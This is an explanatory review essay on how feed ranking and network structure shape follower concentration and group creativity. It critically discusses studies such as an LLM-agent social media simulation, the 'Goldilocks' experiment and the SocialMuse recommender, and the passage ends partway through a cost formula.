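The X experiment shows changes in whom individuals follow, which probably last, but it does not measure how concentrated followers are across the platform. Suppose 100 people each follow one more activist. The share of people who follow activists rises equally whichever activists they choose, but followers become more concentrated if everyone chooses the same famous activist, and may become less concentrated if they choose 100 different activists with small followings.

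The recorded posts give conflicting hints about which is more likely. The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed, so users mostly discovered new accounts through posts that were already popular, though some of those likes may be a result of the algorithm. But the algorithm also showed far fewer posts by news organisations, many of which have large followings. In Bouchaud and colleagues' audit of Twitter, the recommender concentrated views on fewer of the accounts each person followed but also gave small accounts a larger share of the feed.

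Simulations can measure concentration directly if their agents can follow one another. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a text-generating large language model to simulate 500 users. Each agent had a personality based on a respondent to a US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, agents wrote posts about news stories, reposted other agents' posts and decided whom to follow.

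Each agent's feed contained five posts from accounts it followed and five from accounts it did not. In the basic version, posts from accounts the agent did not follow were more likely to appear if they had more reposts. In the chronological version, the newest posts from those accounts appeared instead. The table compares the averages from five runs of each version.

| Measure | Much-reposted posts favoured | Newest posts favoured |
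|---|---|---|
| Gini for followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Gini for reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Average followers per agent | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Followers of the most-followed agent | 203 | 56 |

When the feed favoured much-reposted posts, the leading agent attracted about 40% of the population. Popular posts reached more strangers, some of whom followed the author and later reposted the author's other posts. Chronological order weakened this cycle, and the leading agent's share fell to about 11%. The average number of followers was the same in both versions, so the feed changed whom agents followed but not how many they followed on average.

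Follower counts were still unequal without engagement ranking. Assigning the same number of follows to agents at random would have given a Gini coefficient of only about 0.21. By this rough comparison, removing the preference for heavily reposted posts eliminated about half of the inequality beyond what chance would produce.

Reposts probably explain some of the rest. When an agent reposts a stranger's post, the agent's followers see it and may follow the stranger, even in a chronological feed. An author whose posts attract reposts can still build a lead this way. The agents' shared preferences could have the same effect, since an author whose posts appeal to many agents will gain more followers under any ranking rule.

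Larooij and Törnberg conclude that high inequality can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic version is weak evidence for this, because it filled half of each feed with posts chosen partly by popularity. The chronological version is a better test, and it supports the more moderate conclusion that inequality can arise without engagement ranking but is much worse with it.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real platforms. Language models may make more similar choices than people do, which would exaggerate concentration. Larooij and Törnberg also tested a deliberately extreme form of each change, and they describe the effects as upper limits on what a real platform could achieve. They did not measure whether users would enjoy the chronological feed, and people used the algorithmic feed more in the experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram.

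The chronological feed spread followers more evenly, but it also strengthened the link between how partisan agents were and how many followers they had. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when a feed does not filter by popularity.

They also tried promoting the posts with the fewest reposts. The most-followed agent then had 132 followers, fewer than in the basic version but more than twice as many as in the chronological one. Favouring unpopular posts therefore spread followers less evenly than ignoring popularity.

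## Deciding whether a group needs concentrated or spread-out attention

Ignoring popularity can spread followers more evenly, but an even spread is not always good for the group. When attention goes to the best contributors, many people learn from the same good work. In the earlier example, this overlap left the two designers with four fewer distinct ideas. But if a hundred doctors learn about the same dangerous drug combination, all their patients are safer.

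### How good sources inspire people and make them more alike

Baten, Bagley and colleagues (2019), in *Creativity in temporal social networks*, studied both effects by asking people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick. Each of six trials had six sources, who recorded their ideas in advance, and 36 seekers, who viewed those ideas for inspiration. In each of five rounds, the seekers listed ideas alone for three minutes, saw the ideas of the two sources they followed, and then had three more minutes to add to their lists. Half of the seekers could change whom they followed after each round, while the other half kept their assigned sources.

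Seekers who had a choice moved towards the sources with the rarest and most novel ideas. Rarity and novelty explained about 72% of the variation in the sources' final popularity. Seekers who followed at least one popular source generally did better than those who followed none, perhaps because the popular sources' ideas overlapped less with what the seekers had already thought of.

But seekers who chose the same two sources also had increasingly similar ideas, although they never saw each other's work. By the fifth round, their ideas were more alike than those of pairs who shared one source or none. Seekers who could choose their sources did not consistently outperform those who couldn't, perhaps because the benefits and drawbacks roughly cancelled out.

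People who choose the same sources may already think in similar ways, so the shared sources may not fully explain their similarity. Among seekers with assigned sources, pairs who had both sources in common were no more alike than other pairs.

Ahmed and Baten (2026), in *From semantic memory to collective creativity*, separated these explanations in a simulation. Each agent had its own network of associated concepts and produced ideas by moving at random from one concept to the next. An agent took inspiration from a source by adding the associations in the source's path to its own network. Two agents' later ideas overlapped more when they used the same source than when they used different ones. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, rose by only 0.026, but the agents had no shared tastes or contact that could explain the rise, so a shared source was enough to create some redundancy in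 this model.

Physics shows a similar pattern. *Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) identified 303 "superstars" among 292,394 authors in American Physical Society journals, based on how many highly cited papers they had written. For each superstar, it compared the 10% of citing authors who cited that person most often with the half who did so least. The frequent citers' papers received about 40% more citations but were 8% more similar to one another. The published version, *The innovation trade-off* (2025), concludes that focusing attention and resources on superstars has drawbacks for academia. However, authors who often cite the same physicist probably work on the same topics, which would make their papers similar anyway.

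The best arrangement depends on how similarly people respond to the same source. Baten and colleagues (2019) simulated two extremes. When a source inspired different ideas in everyone, the group produced the most rare ideas if all seekers followed the best sources. When a source inspired exactly the same ideas in everyone, that arrangement produced no rare ideas. Real people fall between these extremes, which suggests that a group might do best by spreading its attention over several good sources.

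### The "Goldilocks" experiment

Baten, Aslin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Novel idea generation in social networks is optimized by exposure* by manipulating the follower counts that seekers saw. They used the same task in four trials, each with six sources and with 72 seekers divided equally between four conditions. After every round, all seekers read and rated all six sources' ideas before choosing two to follow, so only the displayed follower counts differed between conditions.

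In the first condition, seekers saw no follower counts. The researchers used these seekers' choices to rank the sources from most to least popular and divide them into three pairs. The table illustrates the conditions with the six sources from the earlier Gini example. Those sources had 36 follows in total, as many as 18 seekers would make by following two sources each.

| Condition | Count shown for the top pair | Middle pair | Bottom pair |
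|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | None | None | None |
| True counts | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Partial decentralisation | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Extreme decentralisation | 6 | 10 | 20 |

The false counts influenced the seekers. A source tended to gain more real followers in conditions where its displayed count was higher (a correlation of 0.52), and seekers rated its ideas as slightly more novel (0.11). Extreme decentralisation produced the lowest Gini coefficient for followers, probably because seekers followed some sources for the quality of their ideas and others for their false counts.

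Seekers had the largest number of rare ideas under partial decentralisation, and each group of 18 also produced the largest total number of distinct ideas. Under extreme decentralisation, seekers had the fewest rare ideas and the least variety within their own lists. Showing the true counts made no detectable difference compared with showing none.

Partial decentralisation shifted some attention from the best sources to the next best, so seekers still saw good ideas but were less likely to see the same ones. The seekers' own ideas overlapped less than in any other condition. Extreme decentralisation spread attention most evenly, but it directed more of it to the weakest sources, whose ideas seem to have prompted obvious responses that many seekers had in common. It therefore produced the most redundancy, so a platform that chose the condition with the lowest Gini coefficient would have chosen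 the worst of the four.

The advantage of partial decentralisation depends partly on how the researchers defined success. An idea counted as rare only if no more than two of the 18 seekers in a condition had it, so reducing overlap raises the score almost by definition. The variety of each person's own ideas did not clearly improve. The experiment is therefore better evidence that partial decentralisation increases the number of distinct ideas in a group than that it makes individuals more creative.

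The evidence that followers were partly spread out is also indirect. Under partial decentralisation, the Gini coefficient was lower among the top four sources than among all six. But leaving out the least popular sources often lowers the coefficient even if nobody changes whom they follow. In the earlier example, it falls from 0.30 to 0.22. Comparing the top four sources across conditions would be a better check.

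With only one intermediate condition, the experiment can't show how much decentralisation is best. A platform could also spread attention by varying which good contributors it suggests, without displaying false counts. Researchers later used data from these creativity experiments to train SocialMuse to make such suggestions.

### When a central person helps a group change its mind

For *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) asked 1,620 people in groups of nine to solve a murder mystery. Unlike a list of unusual uses for a brick, a murder mystery has one right answer that everyone benefits from knowing. Participants had to both search for new solutions (exploration) and use the best one found so far (exploitation).

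Participants had 15 minutes to search for clues and share them with their network neighbours, whose current answers they could see. For the first five minutes, the clues pointed to the wrong suspect. Information identifying the real culprit then became available, and after ten minutes a new clue ruled out the wrong suspect. To succeed, a group had to abandon an answer that most of its members had already accepted.

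The researchers tested each of six networks with 30 groups. They also created artificial groups of unconnected people by combining the results of participants who had received no information from others.

| Network | Average number correct out of nine | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One central person linked to eight others | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Central group linked to outer members | 4.4 | 4 |
| Central group that mainly receives information | 4.0 | 4 |
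| Everyone linked to everyone | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three linked teams of three | 3.2 | 3 |
| No links | 3.2 | 3 |
| Central group that mainly sends information | 3.1 | 2.5 |

When everyone was linked, groups tended to do either very well or very badly. In at least half of them, no more than one person had the right answer at the end, while in others the right answer spread to most members. Groups with one central person avoided most of the bad results and kept most of the good ones. They did better on average than fully linked groups, but that difference was only marginally significant. The reduction in very poor results was clearer.

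The outer members could not share clues or answers directly with one another, so they were less likely to settle on the same wrong suspect. An outer member connected only to the central person had the same answer as that person about 55% of the time. In networks where a person could see eight others, the figure was 85% to 100% when all eight agreed.

Because of this independence, the central person could learn from about 3.1 different answers at a time, compared with 2.4 for someone in a fully linked group. The central person was often the third to adopt the right answer, after two outer members had found it. After that, 64% of the outer members who were still wrong corrected their answers. Only 29% did so when the central person had not adopted the right answer.

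These figures alone cannot establish the mechanism, because an easy clue could have helped the central person and the outer members at about the same time. The networks with mostly one-way links are a better test. When the central group mainly sent information, it had little chance to learn from the outer members, and only 32% of its members were right at the end, compared with 51% when information flowed both ways. When the central group mainly received information, 49% of its members were right, but they could not pass the answer on to many others.

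The published version, *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment* (Bernstein, Shore and Jang, 2023), also concludes that centralisation helps only when information flows both ways. This makes it risky to use the result to argue for concentrating a social platform's followers on a few accounts. Someone with a million followers can send them all a post but can't read a million replies, so a follow network with a few very popular accounts may resemble the worst network in the table more than the best.

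The researchers also chose the central people at random. Central people in real organisations may have more experience, but they may also be more attached to their own ideas, and others may hesitate to contradict them.

### When central influence improves a group's estimate

People often defend equal influence on the grounds that individual errors cancel out when a group averages its guesses. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that this depends on how the first guesses are distributed. In their model, one randomly chosen person has extra influence:

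group estimate = ω × central person's guess + (1 − ω) × average of all guesses

When ω is 0, everyone has equal influence. When ω is 1, only the central person's guess counts.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and five people guess 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The average is exactly right, so giving one person extra influence cannot improve it. If the last person guesses 620 instead, the average rises to 200. With ω = 0.5, the group's estimate is then between 140 and 155 if one of the first four people is central, and 410 if the fifth person is. Giving one person extra influence therefore brings the group closer to the truth in four cases out of five.

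However, the average error in this example is 100 with either equal or central influence, because the one bad case under central influence has an error of 310. The model measures how often central influence helps, not how much, and Almaatouq and colleagues caution that the choice of measure can affect which arrangement looks better.

Real estimation tasks often resemble the second example, with most people guessing low and a few guessing far too high. Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and compared the initial guesses with two standard distributions, one symmetrical and one with a long tail of high values. Groups with more centralised influence had smaller errors when the long-tailed distribution was the better fit, while those with less centralised influence did better when the symmetrical one was.

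A group can check how its guesses are distributed before anyone knows the answer. But if the only problem is a few wild guesses, taking the median may be simpler than giving one person more influence. In the second example, the median is exactly 100.

### Learning from neighbours and from an algorithm

These studies varied the network or the influence of its members, but none included a recommender. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) simulated 100 agents who could learn from their network neighbours or from an algorithm that had access to every skill in the population.

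The skills were arranged in levels. An agent had to learn one skill at each level before moving to the next, and could not later replace it with a better one. About half of the possible skills had no value, and a few were worth around 50. Each agent started with 1,000 units of effort and went through the following steps:

1. With a probability of 1 in 100, a newcomer with no skills replaced the agent.
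2. With probability r, the algorithm suggested the most valuable skill that anyone had discovered at the agent's next level. Learning it cost 1 unit.
3. Otherwise, the agent looked at the neighbour whose skills had the highest total value and copied that neighbour's skill at the next level. This cost 5 units.
4. If there was nothing to copy, the agent tried to invent a skill. This cost 10 units and failed whenever the new skill turned out to be worthless.

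Agents therefore explored only when they had nothing to copy. As r rose, they reached higher levels, but the population discovered fewer different skills. An agent's payoff was the total value of its skills. At every network density, the average payoff was highest at an intermediate r, where agents relied partly on their neighbours and partly on the algorithm.

Suppose ten agents are ready for the next level. If the first agent invents a skill worth 4 and the algorithm immediately suggests it to the other nine, the group's total is 40. If four agents instead invent skills worth 2, 4, 4 and 30 before the algorithm suggests the best one to the remaining six, the total is 40 + 6 × 30 = 220. If all ten invent their own skills, worth 10 on average, the total is 100. The group does best when several agents explore and the rest copy the best discovery.

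Learning from neighbours can preserve some exploration because neighbours often have nothing new to teach, so an agent has to invent something instead. This is more likely when an agent has fewer neighbours, and the algorithm can then spread any valuable discoveries. Payoff was highest when agents had one neighbour on average and used the algorithm about 70% of the time. In denser networks, the best rate of algorithm use was lower, and so was the payoff at that rate. Agents with many neighbours can already copy most of what they need, so using the algorithm more mainly reduces exploration.

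Czaplicka and colleagues also tried a version in which agents chose a neighbour to copy from at random. This worked badly without the algorithm, since a random neighbour often had nothing useful to teach. But when agents used the algorithm frequently, random copying produced higher payoffs than copying the most successful neighbour. Failed attempts to copy led to more inventions, which the algorithm then spread.

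The algorithm gives each agent the best skill available at that moment, but using the algorithm all the time reduces the average payoff, even though a skill is worth just as much when everyone has it. Concentration can therefore harm a group by stopping people from looking for something better.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that agents invent only when they can't copy. Some people invent because they enjoy it or want to stand out, and a recommendation might give them something to build on. The model's algorithm also uses the exact value of every skill, which a real recommender has to estimate. The 70% optimum is therefore not a target for a real platform. The more useful prediction is that people with few connections gain more from an algorithm than people who can already learn from many others.

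### Which features of the task matter

A group that wants a long list of different ideas gains nothing from duplicates, but when people are solving a mystery, a second person who knows the right answer benefits as much as the first. Many tasks fall in between. A second laboratory that repeats an important experiment makes the result more reliable, but a twentieth adds little. For such tasks, a platform could concentrate attention at first and spread it out once enough people are working on the same thing.

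Concentrating attention on the best contributor also requires a reliable way to identify that person. Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Network*, tested this with groups of 12 who estimated correlations from scatter plots over 20 rounds. Some members saw clearer plots than others, but nobody knew who they were. When people could see everyone's past performance and choose whom to follow, the group's error was 18% lower than in a network with fixed links, and 40% lower after they had had several rounds to adjust.

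In simulations, this advantage disappeared as the information about past performance became less reliable. Follower counts may be a poor substitute for that information, because early luck can affect them and the "Goldilocks" experiment found that false counts can change how people judge the same ideas. Even with good information, relying on one person may be a mistake. Averaging the estimates of roughly the best six members balanced accuracy and consistency better than using the best member alone or all 12.

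The best contributor can also change. After the tenth round, Almaatouq and colleagues switched who received the clear plots, and groups with full information about performance adapted by following different people. In their simulations, networks that changed their links quickly did better when such switches were frequent, while slower networks eventually made smaller errors when switches were rare.

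A group that still has a lot to discover needs some people to keep exploring, even if it seems to have found a good answer. Between the fifth and tenth minutes of the murder mystery, most participants had chosen the wrong suspect and fewer than 10% had identified the culprit, although the necessary clues were already available. A recommender that promoted the most popular answer at that point would have spread the wrong one.

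## Building a recommender to improve each person's ideas

Baten and colleagues built SocialMuse to recommend people whose ideas would help a user think of new ones, rather than to favour what is popular or likely to be clicked. In a randomised test with 420 participants, people who received its suggestions produced more new ideas. They also spread their attention more evenly over the sources, although SocialMuse's objective included no target for follower counts.

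### The test

Baten and colleagues tested SocialMuse on the same task as the earlier creativity experiments, listing unusual uses for everyday objects. They ran ten separate trials, each with six idea sources and 36 idea seekers. In each trial, they randomly assigned 18 seekers to a network with suggestions from SocialMuse and the other 18 to a control network with no suggestions. Both networks used the same six sources, so differences in the sources' talent cannot explain differences between the networks.

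All seekers began with two assigned sources. Each of the five rounds used a different object and followed the same procedure as the "Goldilocks" experiment. Seekers had one three-minute attempt alone and a second after seeing their two sources' ideas. They then rated all six sources' ideas and chose two sources for the next round.

Before making this choice, seekers in the SocialMuse network also saw a suggested pair of sources with a short reason. They could ignore the suggestion. Every seeker had already read the ideas of all six sources, so the suggestion could influence their choice but not help them discover a source.

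The top performers in each trial earned a $5 bonus for ideas that nobody else had, so seekers in both networks had a reason to avoid common ones. But seekers never saw each other's ideas, so they could not tell which were already taken. SocialMuse tracked which sources earlier seekers had chosen, which gave it some relevant information that the seekers lacked.

The seekers took part at different times, so each network grew from one seeker to 18. "Network size" below means the number of seekers who had joined so far.

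### What counts as a new idea

SocialMuse's objective is the seeker's marginal distinct idea count in the next round. This is the number of ideas in the seeker's second attempt that nobody in the same network has already produced for that object. Different wordings of the same idea count as one.

In this invented example, three seekers list uses for a brick, with Maya first and Yara last:

| Seeker | Ideas | New when submitted | Produced by nobody else | Equal credit |
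|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Doorstop, paperweight, bookend | 3 | 1 | 1.83 |
| Nils | Doorstop, paperweight, pigment | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Yara | Paperweight, pigment, sundial | 1 | 1 | 1.83 |
| Total | Five distinct ideas | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The "new when submitted" column is the marginal distinct idea count. It adds up to five, the number of distinct ideas in the group. The two totals always match when they cover the same ideas, because every distinct idea has one person who produced it first, and only that person gets a point for it. If Aᵢ is the set of ideas from the i-th seeker,

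Σ |Aᵢ \ (A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aᵢ₋₁)| = |A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ|

where the left side counts each seeker's new ideas and the right side counts the group's distinct ideas.

The individual score therefore already contains information about the group. This follows from the score's design, and the experiment did not test it separately. Each extra point means the seeker has added one idea to the group's pool so far. In the example of the two designers, a recommender that counted all ideas would have no reason to steer Nils away from the sources that inspired Maya. SocialMuse is therefore weak evidence that helping individuals automatically helps the group, because its measure of individual success rewarded adding to the group's pool.

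The score also depends on who comes first. If Yara had gone first and Maya last, Yara would have scored three and Maya one for the same ideas. *MUSERAG* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) includes a measure that avoids this by dividing the credit for each idea equally among everyone who had it. The resulting scores, shown in the last column, also add up to five. Each is a Shapley value, which is a person's marginal contribution averaged over every possible order.

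Baten and colleagues measured non-redundant ideas, meaning ideas that nobody else in the network produced before or after, but did not use equal credit. Like equal credit, this count ignores order, but it totals only two in the example because when two people produce the same idea, neither gets a point.

### How SocialMuse chooses a pair of sources

SocialMuse relies on a model that predicts how many new ideas a seeker will add. Baten and colleagues trained it on data from a total of 360 seekers in three earlier experiments. Each seeker supplied one example per round from the second to the fifth, which gave 1,440 examples. To calculate the scores, the researchers added the seekers to their networks one at a time, in the order they had originally finished.

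The model started with two main groups of features, the pieces of information it could use to make a prediction. The 23 semantic features mostly describe the ideas from the previous round. They include how varied the seeker's ideas were, how varied the two sources' ideas were, and how far apart these sets of ideas were in meaning. This group also includes the number of sources whose gender differs from the seeker's, although that has little to do with meaning.

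Distance in meaning could matter because people may learn little from ideas that resemble their own. In Ahmed and Baten's simulation, a source was less stimulating when its concepts overlapped more with those the recipient had already reached. When the Jaccard index of this overlap rose by 0.10, the recipient reached 0.58 fewer new concepts after the exchange.

The 12 network features describe what other seekers are doing. They include network size and the Gini coefficient for the sources' followers. Most of the others describe a second network, in which two seekers are linked if they follow the same source. If Maya follows sources A and B while Nils follows B and C, they are linked through B. A seeker with many such links shares sources with many others. The model could also use the round number, which captured differences between the objects.

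To make a suggestion, SocialMuse goes through these steps:

1. It lists all 15 possible pairs of the six sources.
2. For each pair, it adds the seeker's two follows to the choices that earlier seekers have made for the next round, then recalculates the network features.
3. It combines these with the semantic features for the pair and predicts how many new ideas the seeker would add.
4. It suggests the pair with the highest prediction.

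The best two sources for an early seeker can therefore be a poor choice for a later one, even if both seekers have similar ideas.

The model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the others. On seekers left out of the training data, it explained 33% of the variation in scores, and its predictions were off by an average of 1.44 ideas. This is a large error, since control seekers in the later test added only about 2.5 new ideas per round. A simple linear model explained 31%, so the more complex method made little difference.

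We can learn little from these figures about how well SocialMuse chooses between pairs. A seeker's own past ideas, the network size and the round number are the same for all 15 pairs, so a model could make fairly good predictions by learning that imaginative people who join early add many new ideas, and still be poor at choosing which sources to suggest. Also, at least some seekers in the training data had chosen their own sources, so the model may rate a pair highly because talented people tended to choose it. The randomised test avoids both problems, because it measures what happened when people received the suggestions.

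### More ideas and a more even spread of followers

The networks with SocialMuse did better on every measure of creativity:

| Average per round | Control | SocialMuse | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas per seeker | 2.49 | 2.95 | +0.46 (0.26 to 0.66) |
| Non-redundant ideas per seeker | 1.70 | 2.10 | +0.40 (0.20 to 0.60) |
| Distinct ideas per network | 55.2 | 63.9 | +8.7 (5.2 to 12.2) |
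| Semantic diversity of a seeker's ideas | 6.52 | 7.22 | +0.70 (0.2 to 1.2) |
| Novelty score of a seeker's best idea | 1.050 | 1.062 | +0.012 (0.002 to 0.022) |
| Gini for the sources' followers | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.07 (−0.09 to −0.05) |

Seekers with suggestions added 18% more new ideas, and their networks produced 16% more distinct ideas. The two gains are closely related, because 18 seekers with 0.46 extra ideas each would add 8.3 ideas to the pool, close to the observed 8.7. The totals match less well. At 2.49 ideas each, 18 seekers would produce only 45 ideas, so the network count must include some that the individual score leaves out.

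The evidence that individual seekers' ideas became more varied or better is weaker. Baten and colleagues measured semantic diversity with the Creativity Quotient, which is the number of concepts in a person's ideas minus the information those concepts share, so a longer list tends to score higher even if its ideas are no more varied on average.

The novelty score for the best idea comes from SemDis, a program that approximates human ratings of novelty. The score rose by only about 1%, and list length could matter here too, because the best of ten ideas will usually score higher than the best of five. Comparing lists of equal length would show whether the suggestions did anything beyond encouraging people to write more.

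The intervals for the individual measures are probably too narrow, because the analysis allowed for repeated measurements of the same seeker but not for seekers in the same network affecting one another's scores and suggestions. The experiment had 360 seekers but only 20 networks.

Counting distinct ideas also requires judgement. One researcher grouped all the ideas, and two assistants independently grouped those of a random quarter of the participants. The participants' scores based on the assistants' groupings agreed well with those based on the researcher's, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82.

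Bangash and colleagues show that the number of distinct ideas counted can depend heavily on who groups them. Two trained coders grouped the ideas of 109 participants in the SocialMuse dataset. One found an average of 400 distinct ideas per object and the other found 231, because the first made finer distinctions. They still largely agreed on which people were the most original. The difference between the SocialMuse and control networks is therefore more reliable than the exact number of ideas in either.

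Retraining SocialMuse regularly would also require a faster way to recognise duplicate ideas. Bangash and colleagues built a system that finds the existing groups most similar to each new idea, then uses a language model to assign the idea to one of them or to a new group. The system's originality scores for participants correlated at 0.89 with scores based on human grouping.

### Why inequality fell only after about ten seekers had joined

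Follower inequality changed moderately. As an illustration, six sources with 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 12 follows have a Gini coefficient of 0.31. If the most popular source loses two follows, one to the source with three and one to the source with four, the coefficient falls to 0.25.

The Gini was significantly lower with SocialMuse only in networks with more than ten seekers. Baten and colleagues think this is because a small pool of ideas contains few duplicates, so the best sources are the best choice for almost everyone. As more people draw on those sources, it becomes harder to find something new in their ideas, and the next-best sources become more useful.

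The same rule can first concentrate attention and then spread it. As a simplified example, suppose source A can inspire ten ideas and source B ten others. Each follower of A thinks of three of its ideas at random, while each follower of B thinks of two. If A already has k followers, the next one adds 3 × 0.7ᵏ new ideas on average, because each earlier follower misses any given idea with probability 0.7. If B has k followers, the next one adds 2 × 0.8ᵏ.

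| Seeker | Expected new ideas from A | Expected new ideas from B | Suggestion | Followers of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00 | 2.00 | A | 1 and 0 |
| Second | 2.10 | 2.00 | A | 2 and 0 |
| Third | 1.47 | 2.00 | B | 2 and 1 |
| Fourth | 1.47 | 1.60 | B | 2 and 2 |
| Fifth | 1.47 | 1.28 | A | 3 and 2 |
| Sixth | 1.03 | 1.28 | B | 3 and 3 |

After two seekers, A has all the followers. After six, the followers are evenly divided, and the group can expect about 11.5 distinct ideas. A recommender that counted all ideas would send all six seekers to A, and the group could expect only 8.8.

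Part of the delay may reflect how the Gini works in tiny networks. A single seeker who follows two of six sources produces a Gini of 0.67, whichever pair they choose, so the recommender cannot affect it. With a few more seekers, chance still makes the Gini vary a lot. SocialMuse might have begun to spread followers before the tenth seeker joined, but with an effect too small to detect.

### Which features influenced the suggestions

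Baten and colleagues used SHAP values to examine why SocialMuse chose one pair over another. SHAP splits a prediction into a positive or negative contribution from each feature. For every suggestion, the researchers identified the feature whose contribution most distinguished the chosen pair from the other 14.

Semantic features became more important as a network grew to about eight seekers, after which network features increasingly dominated. This fits the explanation for the falling Gini coefficient, that the main task is at first to find stimulating sources and later to avoid sources that too many people share.

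But the analysis cannot show that the network features caused the fall. Both changes occurred as networks grew and could have happened together for other reasons. Semantic features can also spread followers out, since people with different ideas may benefit from different sources. A better test would be to run SocialMuse with only semantic features and see whether the Gini still falls.

A model with only network features explained 26% of the variation in scores, compared with 11% for one with only semantic features. But the network features include network size, which SocialMuse cannot control, whichever pair it suggests. Network size has a large effect on the score because later seekers compete with a larger pool of ideas. In the test, each additional seeker reduced the expected score by 0.13, so the eighteenth could expect about 2.2 fewer new ideas than the first. The comparison therefore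 doesn't show that network features are better for choosing sources.

Network size may also explain why the model predicted higher scores for seekers with a high PageRank in the network of shared sources. This result is puzzling because these seekers tend to share sources with many others, which should make their ideas more redundant. But PageRank scores in a network add up to 1, so the average falls from 1/2 with two seekers to 1/18 with 18. A high PageRank may therefore mainly mean that the seeker joined early.

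SHAP values explain the model's predictions, but they do not show what makes people creative. The method for finding the dominant feature is also flawed because it compares the size of contributions and ignores their direction. If a feature lowers the prediction for the chosen pair by 0.6 and changes the predictions for the other pairs by an average of 0.1, it could count as dominant even though it was a reason against the choice.

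This matters because SocialMuse used the result to explain its recommendations to seekers, and some of these explanations may have been misleading. It displayed "Recommended for better inspiration" if the dominant feature was semantic and "Recommended for reducing idea redundancy" otherwise.

### Recommended ideas seemed more novel

The suggestions may also have changed how people judged ideas. Seekers in the SocialMuse networks received different suggestions, so Baten and colleagues could compare ratings of the same idea from seekers who were recommended its source and seekers who weren't. Seekers rated an idea's novelty 0.042 points higher on the five-point scale when its source had been recommended to them, from a baseline of about 3.18. The effect is tiny, equivalent to raising one rating in 24 by a full point.

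Baten and colleagues interpret this as priming, meaning that the label "recommended" made the ideas seem more novel. False follower counts also slightly affected novelty ratings in the "Goldilocks" experiment. But SocialMuse chose its suggestions partly by how different a source's ideas were from the seeker's own, so it may have recommended sources whose ideas really were newer to the seeker. The analysis adjusted for the idea, the source and the seeker, but not for how well a particular source suited a particular seeker. Adding the label to randomly chosen sources would separate the two explanations.

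If the priming effect is real, ratings collected after a recommendation are a poor measure of its quality. A recommender trained on such ratings would treat part of its own influence as evidence of quality. SocialMuse's objective avoids this particular feedback loop because it uses the number of ideas seekers produce instead of their ratings of the sources.

### What caused the improvement

The control networks received no suggestions at all, so the test shows the effect of the whole SocialMuse package. At least four parts of it could have helped:

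- The model may have matched seekers with sources that suited them.
- The suggestions may have spread seekers over more sources, whichever seeker followed which source.
- Any suggestion, even a random one, may have made seekers think harder about whom to follow.
- The explanations may have reminded seekers to avoid common ideas.

The original test lacked two useful comparison groups. One would receive random suggestions with the same explanations, to show how much the model contributed. The other would receive suggestions of the most-followed sources, to show whether SocialMuse is better than the kind of recommender platforms already use.

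It also did not randomise decentralisation separately. The SocialMuse networks had both a lower Gini and more distinct ideas, but this does not prove that the lower Gini led to the additional ideas. The "Goldilocks" experiment makes it plausible, since partly redirecting attention from the top sources increased the number of distinct ideas. A direct test could keep each source's follower count the same as under SocialMuse but shuffle which seekers follow which sources. This would show whether the spread of followers is enough to explain the benefit or whether the matching is essential.

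In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in simulation. Ten agents played a version of Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones, such as steam. A program decided which agents would learn about which past combinations, and those agents could then temporarily use the elements involved.

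SocialMuse is designed to improve one person's score at a time, but Colas and colleagues searched for programs that maximised the total number of elements the group discovered. A language model wrote and revised candidate programs, which the researchers tested in repeated simulations. The best program led to 37% more discoveries than the best standard method of sharing.

The researchers then repeated each program's exact schedule of who shared with whom, when, and how much, but chose the shared information at random. With the top programs, average discoveries fell from 88 to 67, about the same as when agents shared nothing, so the pattern of connections did not help without the right content.

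This result suggests that SocialMuse's benefit could also depend on matching people with the right ideas, and that copying its follower counts might not be enough. But an agent in the game may need one particular element to make progress, while a person can take inspiration from many ideas. Colas and colleagues have not yet tested their programs with people, so the shuffled version of SocialMuse would still be worth testing.

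### From six sources to a real platform

The six sources in the experiment recorded their ideas before the seekers arrived. Unlike designers who display their work on a platform such as Behance, they could not learn from the seekers, change their style after gaining followers or lose interest after losing them. On a real platform, the same people both seek and provide inspiration. If a recommender makes their work more varied, later users will have a more varied set of sources, and the benefit could grow in a way the experiment could not detect.

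SocialMuse also compared every possible pair of sources. Six sources form 15 pairs, but 1,000 form 499,500. A large platform would first have to select a small set of candidates, as other recommenders do. Selecting them by popularity could exclude the less-followed sources that SocialMuse tends to favour in larger networks.

The score would also need to change. Seekers in the experiment competed with at most 17 others. On a platform with millions of users, almost every idea has probably already occurred to someone else, so most people's marginal distinct idea count would be close to zero and the recommender would have little to learn from. Comparing each person only with others working on the same problem, or with recent work in the same field, might keep the score useful.

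The model may not transfer easily to other tasks either. The earlier experiments all used the same objects in the same order, so the model was trained on many responses to each one. Designing a poster or planning a scientific study also takes much longer than three minutes, and success depends on quality as well as originality.

No independent group appears to have repeated the test. The *Publications* page of Baten's research group lists the original study but no follow-up trial. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) reused 3,047 ideas that 109 people in the SocialMuse dataset had produced without help, but to study what might happen if people took inspiration from a language model.

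In their theory, a source of inspiration loses value as more people use it, much as a road becomes slower with more traffic. The cost of redundancy to one user is

cost = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

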